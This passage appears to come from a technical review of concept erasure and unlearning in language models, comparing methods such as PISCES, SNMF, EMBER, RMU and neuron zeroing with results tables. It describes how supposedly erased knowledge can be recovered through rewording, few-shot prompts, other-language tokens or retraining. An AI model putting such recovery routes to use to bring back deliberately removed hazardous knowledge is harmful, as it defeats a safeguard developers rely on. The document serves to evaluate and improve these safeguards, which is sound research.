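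After the PISCES edit, Gemma often gave fluent but false answers. It called Draco Malfoy's father Lionel instead of Lucius and named choline as the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. Answers after ELM and RMU edits tended to be obvious evasions, such as calling the question a classic joke. For a developer who wants a model to stop discussing a subject, a confident mistake could be worse than an evasion.

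### How much the features matter

PISCES can erase only what the SAE has learned to represent. For each concept in Gemma, Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated whether the chosen features matched the concept or represented something broader or narrower. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of the original scores.

| Concept | Features | Share that match the concept | Concept accuracy left | Similar subjects | MMLU |
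|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf | 9 | 100% | 3.8 | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Ancient Rome | 4 | 50% | 2.7 | 76.7 | 100.0 |
| Culture of Greece | 8 | 100% | 27.2 | 88.3 | 101.2 |
| Uranium | 7 | 0% | 36.8 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Pornography | 5 | 0% | 40.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 |
| Guns | 17 | 100% | 8.0 | 64.5 | 84.9 |

The SAE had no feature for uranium itself, only features for nuclear matters in general, and the model kept more than a third of its accuracy on uranium after erasure. Across all eleven concepts, remaining accuracy was lower when the feature matched the concept better (correlation −0.72). But this pattern comes entirely from uranium and pornography, and the correlation among the other nine concepts is slightly positive. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that erasure works poorly when no feature fits the concept at all.

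Models also tended to lose more general knowledge when the erased concept had more features (correlation −0.64), which Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to accumulated rebuilding errors. This result depends heavily on one concept, guns, without which the correlation is only about −0.17. Baseball had 13 features, and erasing it lowered MMLU scores by almost nothing.

### What it costs

Erasing one concept from Gemma with PISCES takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as with MEMIT and a fifth as many as with ELM or RMU. Most of these operations score the features against the vocabulary, which an editor has to do only once. Erasing ten concepts with PISCES therefore takes hardly more operations than erasing one, while the other methods need about ten times as many.

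These figures leave out training the SAEs, which takes by far the most compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that RMU takes six operations per weight for each token of training text. By the same rule, training an SAE with 16,384 features on 4 billion tokens, the low end for Gemma Scope, takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training one for each of Gemma's 26 layers takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly 100,000 times as many as the edit. A developer who had to train these SAEs would need to erase some 17,000 concepts before PISCES took less compute than RMU. SAEs for Gemma and Llama are free to download, so only people who want to edit a model without public SAEs have to train their own.

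### Other ways to split up the weights

A cheaper source of directions is semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SNMF), which Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied to MLP layers in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. Collect a layer's activations on some text in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. SNMF approximates it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

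Each column of Z is a feature, a small group of neurons with positive or negative weights. The non-negative matrix Y shows how strongly each feature is present at each token, so a researcher can look up which words produced a feature.

Multiplying a feature z by W₂ gives the direction that its neurons write to the running state. In the three-neuron layer, the feature that guided FeatureErase was (0.95, 0.05, 0.31), and its direction is

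0.95 × (2, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 1) + 0.31 × (1, 1) = (2.21, 0.36)

This is mostly the "Dublin" coordinate. An editor can therefore use the same feature to choose which columns to change and which direction to subtract from them.

Shafran and colleagues tested their features on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features were about as good as public SAEs at distinguishing text about a concept from other text, and better at steering what the model wrote. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes semi-nonnegative factorization as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but notes that few large-scale comparisons exist so far.

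Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, turned this into an erasure method. They factorized each layer's activations on 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. They kept features at least twice as strong on words found only in the concept text as on words found only in the neutral text, then had a language model check that each feature fitted the concept. For each remaining feature, they subtracted its direction from the columns of the neurons in its group:

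new v = v − δ (f·v) f

Setting δ = 1 gives the plain formula. They also tried 4, 7 and 10, which reverse the feature instead of removing it. For example, δ = 4 changes the column (3, 4) to (−9, 4). The edit introduces no rebuilding error because it starts from the original column. It changed fewer than 3% of Gemma's MLP neurons and fewer than 5% of Llama's.

Suslik and colleagues made a similar edit to the neurons' input weights. On its own, the input edit tended to erase more than the output edit, which counts against any method that changes only the columns of W₂, including zeroing. But editing only the inputs would leave the stored contribution in the weights, so they edited both.

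Another method, ROTATE, needs no text. Avrahamy and colleagues observed that a weight vector with one clear meaning gives extreme scores to a few words and ordinary scores to the rest. ROTATE turns a neuron's weight vector toward a nearby direction with this property, sets aside the words it has found, and searches for another direction. The directions found in fifty rounds together recover most of the original vector.

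Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write a description of each direction, then tested whether text matching the description activated the neuron more than other text. It did for 46–71% of ROTATE's directions, compared with 33–49% of SAE directions chosen much as in PISCES. The test covered neurons' input weights, so it does not show that ROTATE would improve an edit to the columns.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) proposes splitting each weight matrix into a product of two larger ones. One separates the overlapping features from the previous layer, and the other packs the results back into the available neurons. If researchers could recover this split in a large model, they could edit one feature without changing the others. However, Avrahamy and colleagues describe the work as limited to small networks.

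### Against other edits, and against zeroing

Suslik and colleagues also retested PISCES on eight of the original eleven concepts. They compared it with their SNMF edit, RMU and *CRISP* (2025), which fine-tunes a model to suppress the SAE features most active on the unwanted text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with settings chosen for open questions. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

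| Method | Gemma, concept | Gemma, similar subjects | Gemma, concept, multiple choice | Llama, concept | Llama, similar subjects | Llama, concept, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0 | 80.8 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 86.2 |
| PISCES | 14.0 | 60.2 | 66.8 | 11.0 | 65.0 | 76.0 |
| SNMF | 11.8 | 62.5 | 57.2 | 10.0 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| CRISP | 7.2 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 13.8 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
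| RMU | 5.8 | 55.0 | 41.5 | 3.5 | 57.5 | 24.2 |

PISCES did worse here than in the first study. In Gemma, it left 23% of the original accuracy on the concepts and 75% on similar subjects, compared with averages of about 16% and 85% for the same eight concepts in the first study. The two papers share authors, so bias against PISCES is unlikely to explain the difference. SNMF did slightly better than PISCES on every measure in the table, and it doesn't need a pretrained SAE.

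PISCES does worse on multiple-choice questions. Gemma still picked the right answer 67% of the time, down from 74%, and it still picked the right answer 60.5% of the time when the settings were chosen for this format. PISCES selects features by the words they promote, so it mainly stops the model from producing those words, and the model can still use what it knows to pick an answer from a list.

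Neither Gur-Arieh and colleagues nor Suslik and colleagues compared their method with column zeroing, so an editor can't use their results to choose between subtracting a direction and zeroing the column. Both groups erased broad concepts, whereas the work on knowledge neurons mostly targets single facts. A feature for Greek culture affects thousands of facts, and an editor who wanted to remove only one of them would need a much narrower direction.

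Avrahamy and colleagues provide some evidence that subtraction is more selective. They gave the model a prompt that gets it to repeat a word, inserted a column in place of that word, and counted the words the model produced. Subtracting one of ROTATE's directions from the column cut the frequency of words associated with that direction by 87–90%. Subtracting a different direction from the same column raised the frequency of those words by 14–24% on average, though this varied widely between cases. Zeroing the column would have removed the words associated with both directions. The experiment only measures what a single column contains, so it doesn't show whether subtraction makes the model forget anything.

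Hakimi and colleagues made the closest comparison of the edits themselves. They erased far more memorized passages by rewriting a few columns to oppose the unwanted word than by zeroing the same columns. PISCES makes much the same kind of reversal, so some of its success may come from that rather than from its precision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by simply setting the features to zero, but they never tried this. Subtracting a feature without reversing it removes less than zeroing the whole column, so where other neurons still support an answer, it would probably leave that answer in place at least as often.

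## Whether the erased knowledge is gone from the model

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from asking an edited model questions. A wrong answer shows that the model has stopped stating the fact, but its weights may still contain the fact in a form that a different prompt or further training would bring out. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit how people prompt and train it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can't, so it matters a great deal whether the edit removed the knowledge or only hid it.

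### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal using the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Suppose the year had been 1949 and the training text had said so. An edit has removed the year only if the edited weights would have come out the same either way, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols:

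I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the original weights, U is the edit, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess, because a model with rough knowledge of history can rule out 1748 as an answer without having learned the correct year.

Column zeroing can't fully meet this standard because it leaves the neurons' input weights and all the other weights unchanged, and training on the real answer shaped those weights. The choice of which columns to zero also depends on the fact. But what remains may be too little to reconstruct the answer, so in practice what matters is how much of it anyone can recover.

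A model can also lose the ability to produce something while still understanding it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. That experiment changed no weights and only suppressed the feature while the model ran, so it doesn't show what zeroing columns would do. But PISCES does change weights, and after it was applied, Gemma could seldom produce the erased answers but could often still pick them from a list.

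Simple question-and-answer tests can make an edit look more effective than it is. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and LLMU, two methods that fine-tune a model to forget harmful information. Rewording the questions in simple ways, or showing the model five examples first, could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance. A more direct check would compare the edited model's internal features with those of a model that never saw the material, but as *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) points out, this requires retraining a model from scratch for every erasure.

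### The relearning test

A relearning test needs only ordinary fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger take a set of facts that an edit should have erased, retrain the edited model on 628 of them, and ask it about the other 157.

The retraining text has to leave out the answers to the test questions, or the model could learn them again. The two groups of facts also have to be independent, so that knowing one group doesn't help with the other. Deeb and Roger checked this with random birth years for invented people. A model that had never learned any of the years scored at most 31.2% on the test group after training on the rest, compared with about 25% for guessing.

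Retraining on some facts can bring back others if the edit suppressed them all in the same way. For instance, an edit might make a model answer wrongly whenever a question concerns biology. Training on a few hundred correct answers could undo this, and the model would then answer other biology questions correctly again.

Deeb and Roger measure the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

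Three fine-tuning methods, including RMU, were tested mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate after retraining was at least 88%. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on material meant to be kept fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the erased knowledge.

Facts that the researchers had added were easier to remove. The recovery rate for the invented birth years was below 35% with two of the three methods, not far above chance. This casts some doubt on the experiments with the Enron emails and the invented phone numbers, because researchers also trained those models on the private details before erasing them. Details from a model's original training may be harder to remove.

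A relearning test can show that knowledge is still in a model, but passing the test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss facts that an edit hides in separate places, such as different layers, because relearning some of them would not bring back the rest. Neuron edits come close to hiding facts this way, since the columns are chosen separately for each fact. A neuron edit could therefore pass the test while leaving much of the information in place.

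Deeb and Roger partly tested for this weakness. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some people's years but not others' by training only the second half, which left the information in the first half unchanged. Accuracy on the forgotten years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. So the test can detect knowledge that an edit to later layers has hidden, at least when a single round of training hides all the facts together.

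### Retraining after PISCES

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a relearning test on PISCES and the four competing methods. They retrained each edited model on text about the erased concept, after filtering out passages that contained answers to the test questions. The table shows each model's accuracy after retraining as a percentage of the original model's, with 95% margins of error.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
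|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 52.1 ± 15.5 | 100.8 ± 7.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.5 ± 11.5 | 102.3 ± 8.9 |
| ELM | 85.4 ± 14.1 | 103.1 ± 10.4 |
| RMU | 79.4 ± 11.0 | 93.2 ± 7.7 |
| PISCES | 51.5 ± 11.2 | 65.4 ± 6.9 |

PISCES held up better than AlphaEdit, ELM and RMU on both models, by more than the margins of error. MEMIT matched it on Gemma, but had also cut Gemma's general knowledge score by 43% and its coherence score by half. A model that damaged may do badly on any question, whether or not it still holds the erased facts.

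Even so, much of the knowledge PISCES erased came back. Accuracy rose from 14.3% to 51.5% of its original level on Gemma, and from 7.7% to 65.4% on Llama. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for improvement.

The test is also less strict than Deeb and Roger's, because facts about one concept are not independent. A passage about Harry Potter's school could help a model guess a teacher's name even if the passage doesn't contain it. The percentages also compare each retrained model with the original model, so they include anything the model learned from the retraining text. Both problems would make every method look worse than it is, but they affect the ranking of the methods less.

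The strength of the PISCES edit may also explain some of its advantage here, since a strong edit could take longer to undo than a weak one even if both leave the same information in the model.

### Editing the token embeddings

Suslik and colleagues think that erased concepts come back partly because most methods ignore the token embeddings, the table that gives each token its initial vector. The vectors for "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" can share a direction before any layer processes them. Editing the MLP layers doesn't change this shared direction, and the researchers suggest it can help the model relearn the concept during retraining.

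Their method, EMBER, breaks embeddings into shared features much as their SNMF edit does with MLP activations. It describes each token's embedding as

e = y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + … + remainder

where each feature zᵢ appears in only 1% of the tokens considered. Typically only one to three of these features belong to the concept. EMBER multiplies their part of the sum by a strength δ and subtracts it from the embeddings of tokens that occur in text about the concept but not in neutral text. This changes at most 86 embeddings in Gemma and 174 in Llama, less than 0.14% of either vocabulary.

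The full method combines EMBER with SNMF, which edits both the input and the output weights of the MLP layers. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly, averaged over five runs on five concepts. Guessing would score 25%. The retraining text again left out the answers.

| Method | Gemma, edited | Gemma, retrained | Llama, edited | Llama, retrained |
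|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER alone | 52.1 | 57.4 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| SNMF | 48.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 54.2 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 40.1 | 47.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| CRISP | 39.4 | 62.6 | 32.6 | 74.2 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 47.5 | 26.1 | 50.2 |
| RMU | 44.8 | 58.9 | 23.0 | 67.9 |
| RMU + EMBER | 31.8 | 51.8 | 22.7 | 44.8 |

Adding EMBER lowered accuracy after retraining in all six comparisons, by 7 to 24 percentage points. In the main experiment, on 18 concepts, Llama scored 35% after SNMF, EMBER and retraining, compared with 70% for RMU, 76% for CRISP and 84% for the unedited model. After the 25% expected from guessing is subtracted from each score, Llama ended up with about 17% of its original knowledge after the combined edit and 76% after RMU.

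Models edited with SNMF alone regained only 6 points of accuracy on Gemma and 9 on Llama. Adding the embedding edit, EMBER, barely changed those gains, so it doesn't explain why they are small. EMBER mostly helped by lowering the starting accuracy. The SNMF models also had less to regain, because SNMF had erased less than CRISP or RMU on both Gemma and Llama. For RMU, adding EMBER cut the rebound on Llama from 45 points to 22 but increased it on Gemma from 14 to 20.

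EMBER also probably does not work mainly by removing information. Replacing the same embeddings with the vocabulary's average embedding should destroy whatever they held about the concept, yet Llama still answered 69.6% of the questions about the 18 concepts correctly afterwards, compared with 45.8% after EMBER. The difference probably comes from the strength of the edit. A δ of 1 would remove the concept's features exactly, but Suslik and colleagues tried values up to 200, and erasure on Llama kept improving until δ reached about 50 to 100, where the embeddings point strongly away from the concept.

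The edited model may therefore still contain knowledge about Harry Potter but fail to retrieve it when given the relevant words. When Suslik and colleagues asked an edited Gemma who Hermione is, it responded with a request for more context. They also expect that a question using tokens from another language would bypass the edit. They edited only the input embeddings, because even small changes to the matrix that scores output words badly damaged the model's writing. Gemma originally uses the same numbers for both, so an unedited copy of the embeddings remains in the output matrix.

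### How other layers make up for a missing part

An answer can also survive an edit without any retraining, because other parts of the model compensate for what the edit removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model. On 1,209 factual prompts, the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. When the replaced output came from an attention layer in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

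These experiments disabled whole attention layers, so the 70% is not an estimate for zeroed MLP columns. But the behavior of the late MLP layers may help explain Balogh's result, in which zeroing neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer usually made the correct answer more likely. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads in several families of models. It was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect.

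Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the model doesn't react to damage at all. On their account, some later units always counteract an earlier one in proportion to its signal, so they counteract it less when the signal weakens. Suppose one neuron adds 6 to the score of "Dublin" and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 3. Zeroing the first neuron's column removes both the 6 and the opposing 3, so the score falls by only 3.

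They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons between its normal value and its value on the opposite statement, and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

contribution = constant + γ × signal

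Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, meaning they opposed the signal. A line fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. The study covers only one task, and the researchers picked units whose output words concerned truth or falsity, so the share of opposing units could be quite different for other tasks or units.

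Their analysis also shows that zero is not a neutral value. If a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, zeroing its column has the same effect as setting the activation to 0, which is even further from 5 than 3 is. The edit then pushes the model toward "false" on every statement, when the aim was only to remove the difference between true and false statements.

Compensation happens as soon as the edited model runs, so ordinary reliability tests already include its effect. It also influences which neurons an editor finds. Attribution scores measure a neuron's effect after later layers have responded, so a neuron whose loss those layers largely make up for gets a low score and may not be selected. The spare sets of neurons that Chen and colleagues call degenerate cause much the same problem.

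### Refilling a zeroed column

Because a zeroed neuron still responds to the same text as before, further training can fill its column again. If *g* is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for neuron *i* are

gradient on the column vᵢ = aᵢ × *g*

gradient on the activation aᵢ = vᵢ · *g*

The gradient on the column depends on the activation and the output error, not on the column's current values, so it can be large even when the column is zero. The gradient on the activation does depend on the column, so it starts at exactly zero. Because the neuron's weights in the first matrix get their gradient through the activation, the first update doesn't change them, apart from any weight decay.

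In the three-neuron layer used earlier, neuron 1 has an activation of 3 on "The capital of Ireland is", and the editor has set its column to (0, 0). Suppose someone trains the model on this sentence with the answer "Dublin". Let *g* be (−0.5, 0), so a higher score for "Dublin" would reduce the loss. The gradient on the column is 3 × (−0.5, 0) = (−1.5, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the column becomes (0.15, 0), and the neuron again adds 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 to the score of "Dublin". From the next step on, training can change the input weights too.

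The word "Dublin" came from the training text, however, not from anything left in the column. If the text had said that the capital of France is Paris, and neuron 1 had been active on it, the column would have moved toward "Paris". Refilling the column therefore makes it easy to teach the fact again, but it doesn't reveal the old answer. If a zeroed fact came back in a relearning test that left out the answers, the information would have to come from other weights, such as other columns or attention layers. If a neuron is completely inactive on the new text, its column gets no gradient and stays at zero.

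This argument is an inference from the algebra. It shows which weights training can change at first, but not how quickly a real model would refill the zeroed columns or whether it would use other neurons instead.

### Retraining models with half their neurons zeroed

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) zeroed neurons to remove a broad concept, rather than single facts, and then retrained the models. They first fine-tuned three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to label names of people, places and organizations in news text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names than to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. The table gives each model's F1 score, a measure of labeling accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

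| Model and neurons zeroed | Before | After zeroing | After 2 rounds of retraining | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After zeroing, DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability to label place names, then regained most of it after two passes through the training data. But that data included labeled place names, so the model could have relearned the task from them. The original fine-tuning took only three passes, so recovering most of the ability in two is weak evidence that the zeroed model had kept anything specific to the task.

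In DistilGPT2, zeroing the place-name neurons lowered the score by only 0.05, while zeroing random ones lowered it by 0.22, so the chosen neurons can't have been the most important ones for the task. The paper gives no random comparison for DistilBERT, where the collapse may be due to losing half the neurons, regardless of which ones.

The experiment is more informative about where in the model a relearned concept ends up. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to place names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. Many of the neurons that took over had previously responded to related words. One in layer 5 originally responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", and after retraining it also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is loose.

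Keeping the zeroed columns at zero would not have prevented the model from relearning the concept, because the concept moved to neurons that the edit had left intact. Lo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to repeat the edit during later training to keep the concept from reappearing in neurons in earlier layers.

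## Combining zeroed neurons with training

Training can refill a zeroed column, but researchers have also used training to make erasure work better. Some locate neurons in a finished model and fine-tune only those neurons, with or without zeroing them first. Others set neurons aside before training begins, so that the knowledge they may want to remove collects there.

### Training only the located neurons

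*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) builds on gradient difference, a fine-tuning method that raises the model's loss on the material to forget and lowers it on the material to keep. SIMU freezes most of the model and trains only the attention layers' projection matrices and the value vectors of selected MLP neurons.

The selection step adapts DEPN's use of integrated gradients to models that generate text from left to right. It scores each neuron by its effect on the loss over all the examples to forget, and selects neurons that score above a set fraction of the highest score in their layer. Any layer whose highest score is positive therefore contributes at least one neuron, even if the layer has little to do with the material to forget.

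The printed formula appears to have the wrong sign. If only one neuron varies, its score is roughly the loss with the neuron active minus the loss with it at zero. Suppose a neuron raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.1 to 0.6. The loss falls from 2.30 to 0.51, so the neuron's score is −1.79. SIMU keeps the neurons with the highest scores, so the formula as printed would select neurons that make the answer less likely. Agarwal and colleagues may have reversed the sign or used absolute values in their code.

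The training itself uses Sophia, an optimizer that takes account of how sharply the loss curves. Each weight moves by

step = −η × clip(m ÷ max(γh, ε), 1)

where *m* is a running average of the gradient, *h* a running estimate of the curvature, η the learning rate, and γ and ε are constants. If *m* is 0.02 and γh is 0.1, the weight moves by 0.2η. If γh is only 0.01, the ratio is 2, and clipping limits the move to η. SIMU applies its mask to both running averages and to the final update, so the other value vectors stay exactly as they were.

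The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on TOFU, the questions about invented authors.

| Model | Method | Answers to forget | Answers to keep | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 85.3 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gradient difference with Sophia | 10.3 | 72.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | SIMU | 20.0 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
| OLMo 1B | None | 77.5 | 78.8 | 48.7 |
| OLMo 1B | Gradient difference with Sophia | 22.8 | 78.0 | 38.5 |
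| OLMo 1B | SIMU | 10.3 | 75.5 | 42.7 |

On Llama, SIMU kept more of the knowledge it was meant to preserve but also left twice as many of the answers it was meant to erase, and the two methods' overall scores were almost identical (0.796 for both). SIMU did better than the unrestricted method on LUME, a benchmark of creative texts, fake personal details and real documents. Both methods reduced Llama's accuracy on the questions to forget to zero, but SIMU kept 71% of the other answers correct, compared with 62% for the unrestricted method.

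These results don't show that the choice of neurons mattered, because the main comparison includes no random mask. Lee and colleagues had found that training random value vectors worked as well as training located ones. SIMU also trains the attention projections freely, so some of the forgetting may happen there.

### Dividing by importance for other knowledge

SIMU's score, like Dai and colleagues', looks only at the material to forget. A neuron that supports a thousand other facts can still come top. MANU, which Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, developed for models that read both images and text, uses a ratio instead:

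score = importance on material to forget ÷ (importance on material to keep + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. MANU ranks all MLP neurons by this score and zeroes the weights of the top few percent.

The three-neuron layer from the earlier examples shows what the division does. Here a neuron's importance is its average absolute activation, as in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), and ε is 0.1. The material to forget is the two wordings of the question about Ireland's capital, and the material to keep is the question about Joyce's birthplace.

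| Neuron | Importance, to forget | Importance, to keep | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 25 |

Attribution on the original wording picked neuron 1, and zeroing it also made the model lose Joyce's birthplace. The ratio picks neuron 3 instead. Zeroing that neuron leaves the answer about Joyce alone and lowers the score of "Dublin" on the paraphrase from 4.4 to 0.4, below the competing word's score of 3. But on the original wording the score falls only from 7 to 6, and the model still answers "Dublin", because the ratio passed over neuron 1, which contributes the most to that score.

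The ratio protects only what the editor includes in the denominator. Wang and colleagues want a model to stop recognizing a person in pictures but still answer written questions about that person, so they add those questions to the material to keep. The ratio also ignores absolute size. If ε is very small, a neuron that is nearly inactive everywhere can rank high, even though zeroing it changes almost nothing.

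MANU's own definition of importance is more complicated, and I find it hard to justify for erasing facts.

 It adds up four measures, three of which compare a neuron's activity on images with text to its activity on text alone. The simplest is

|average with images − average on text| ÷ (their sum + ε)

With averages of 5 and 1 this gives about 0.67, and with averages of 5 and 5 it gives 0. A neuron that responds the same way to a person's photograph and a written description therefore scores 0 on three of the four measures, however closely it is tied to that person. The fourth measure, the spread of the activations, has no upper limit and could outweigh the other three in the sum.

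Liu and colleagues tested MANU on MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented personal profiles, after fine-tuning the models on them. The table shows LLaVA 1.5 7B's accuracy (%) on multiple-choice questions when the goal was to forget a tenth of the profiles.

| Neurons zeroed | Profiles to forget | Profiles to keep | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 46.7 | 51.8 |
| 2% | 38.4 | 44.9 | 48.0 |
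| 5% | 37.8 | 41.6 | 45.0 |
| 10% | 34.8 | 34.2 | 43.1 |

At 2%, the edit was fairly selective, lowering scores by 11 points on the profiles to forget and 2 points on the profiles to keep. Going from 2% to 10% lowered scores by less than 4 more points on the profiles to forget, but by nearly 11 more on those to keep. After the 2% edit, the model still gave 72% as many correct answers as before to fill-in-the-blank questions about the profiles to forget. Liu and colleagues call the work a preliminary study and leave its resistance to attacks for later research.

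### Zeroing first and training afterwards

*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MIP-Editor, which uses training to repair the damage from zeroing neurons. MIP-Editor looks for a path of neurons through the layers, starting at the first. At each layer, it tries every neuron, scaling it up from zero together with the neurons already on the path, and keeps the one that gives the path the highest score. The score is a sum of gradients for text and a sum of squared gradients for images. Squaring removes the sign, so for images a neuron that makes the answer less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

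Scaling several layers together could in principle find neurons in different layers that back each other up, which whole-layer scaling misses. But the search decides on the early layers first, while the later ones run as usual, so it may drop an early neuron before considering its backup in a later layer.

MIP-Editor then sets the path neurons to zero and trains only those neurons with a version of RMU, so they don't stay at zero.

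Li and colleagues compared MIP-Editor with MANU on MLLMU-Bench, with 5% of the profiles to forget. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Method | Forget, with image | Keep, with image | Forget, text only | Keep, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | None | 39.2 | 37.7 | 49.6 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | MANU | 36.0 | 34.5 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | MIP-Editor | 4.8 | 58.2 | 9.6 | 36.8 |
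| LLaVA 1.5 7B | None | 56.8 | 51.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | MANU | 56.0 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | MIP-Editor | 38.4 | 47.2 | 36.8 | 47.3 |

The paper calls the rise from 37.7% to 58.2% a 54% improvement in retaining general knowledge. But a model can't retain more than it had, so the rise probably comes from training on the profiles to keep. The 4.8% is also suspiciously low. If these are the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, random guessing would score higher unless each had more than 20 options, so the edited model was probably avoiding the right answer or giving no valid one.

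The results for LLaVA are less dramatic and easier to believe. On CLEAR, another benchmark of invented people, MIP-Editor cut Qwen's accuracy from 72% to 3% on the image questions it was meant to forget, but also from 73% to 24% on those it was meant to keep.

### The 2026 comparisons

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on MLLMU-Bench under a common protocol. MIP-Editor tied for first overall and MANU came seventh. Higher is better in every column of the table.

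| Model or method | Overall | Forgetting | Retained ability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.622 | 0.687 | 0.421 | 0.759 |
| Never trained on the profiles to forget | 0.638 | 0.696 | 0.444 | 0.776 |
| MANU | 0.627 | 0.684 | 0.439 | 0.758 |
| MIP-Editor | 0.647 | 0.717 | 0.451 | 0.773 |
| Gradient difference | 0.647 | 0.781 | 0.400 | 0.760 |

MANU had the lowest forgetting score of the ten, slightly below the model with no unlearning. MIP-Editor did better, but it only tied for first with gradient difference, which selects no neurons. Both scored higher than the model that had never seen the profiles, which should be the ideal, so small differences in the overall score mean little. Chen, He and colleagues tried 27 settings for MIP-Editor and three for MANU, and chose among them using the same test questions on which they report results.

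MANU fared worse on facts that models had learned in their original training. *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real public figures and did not teach the models any facts about them beforehand. The methods had to erase either all facts about 30% of the people, only the sensitive facts about each person, or a set of facts that language models judged the person would want removed. The table shows how much of the correct answers' wording the models reproduced when shown a picture, before and after MANU.

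| Model | Facts to erase | To forget | To keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | All, for 30% of people | 0.707 → 0.584 | 0.714 → 0.590 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Sensitive | 0.627 → 0.598 | 0.750 → 0.683 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Chosen for each person | 0.625 → 0.556 | 0.742 → 0.604 |
| Gemma 3 12B | All, for 30% of people | 0.639 → 0.544 | 0.720 → 0.545 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Sensitive | 0.584 → 0.463 | 0.679 → 0.543 |
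| Gemma 3 12B | Chosen for each person | 0.574 → 0.451 | 0.675 → 0.519 |

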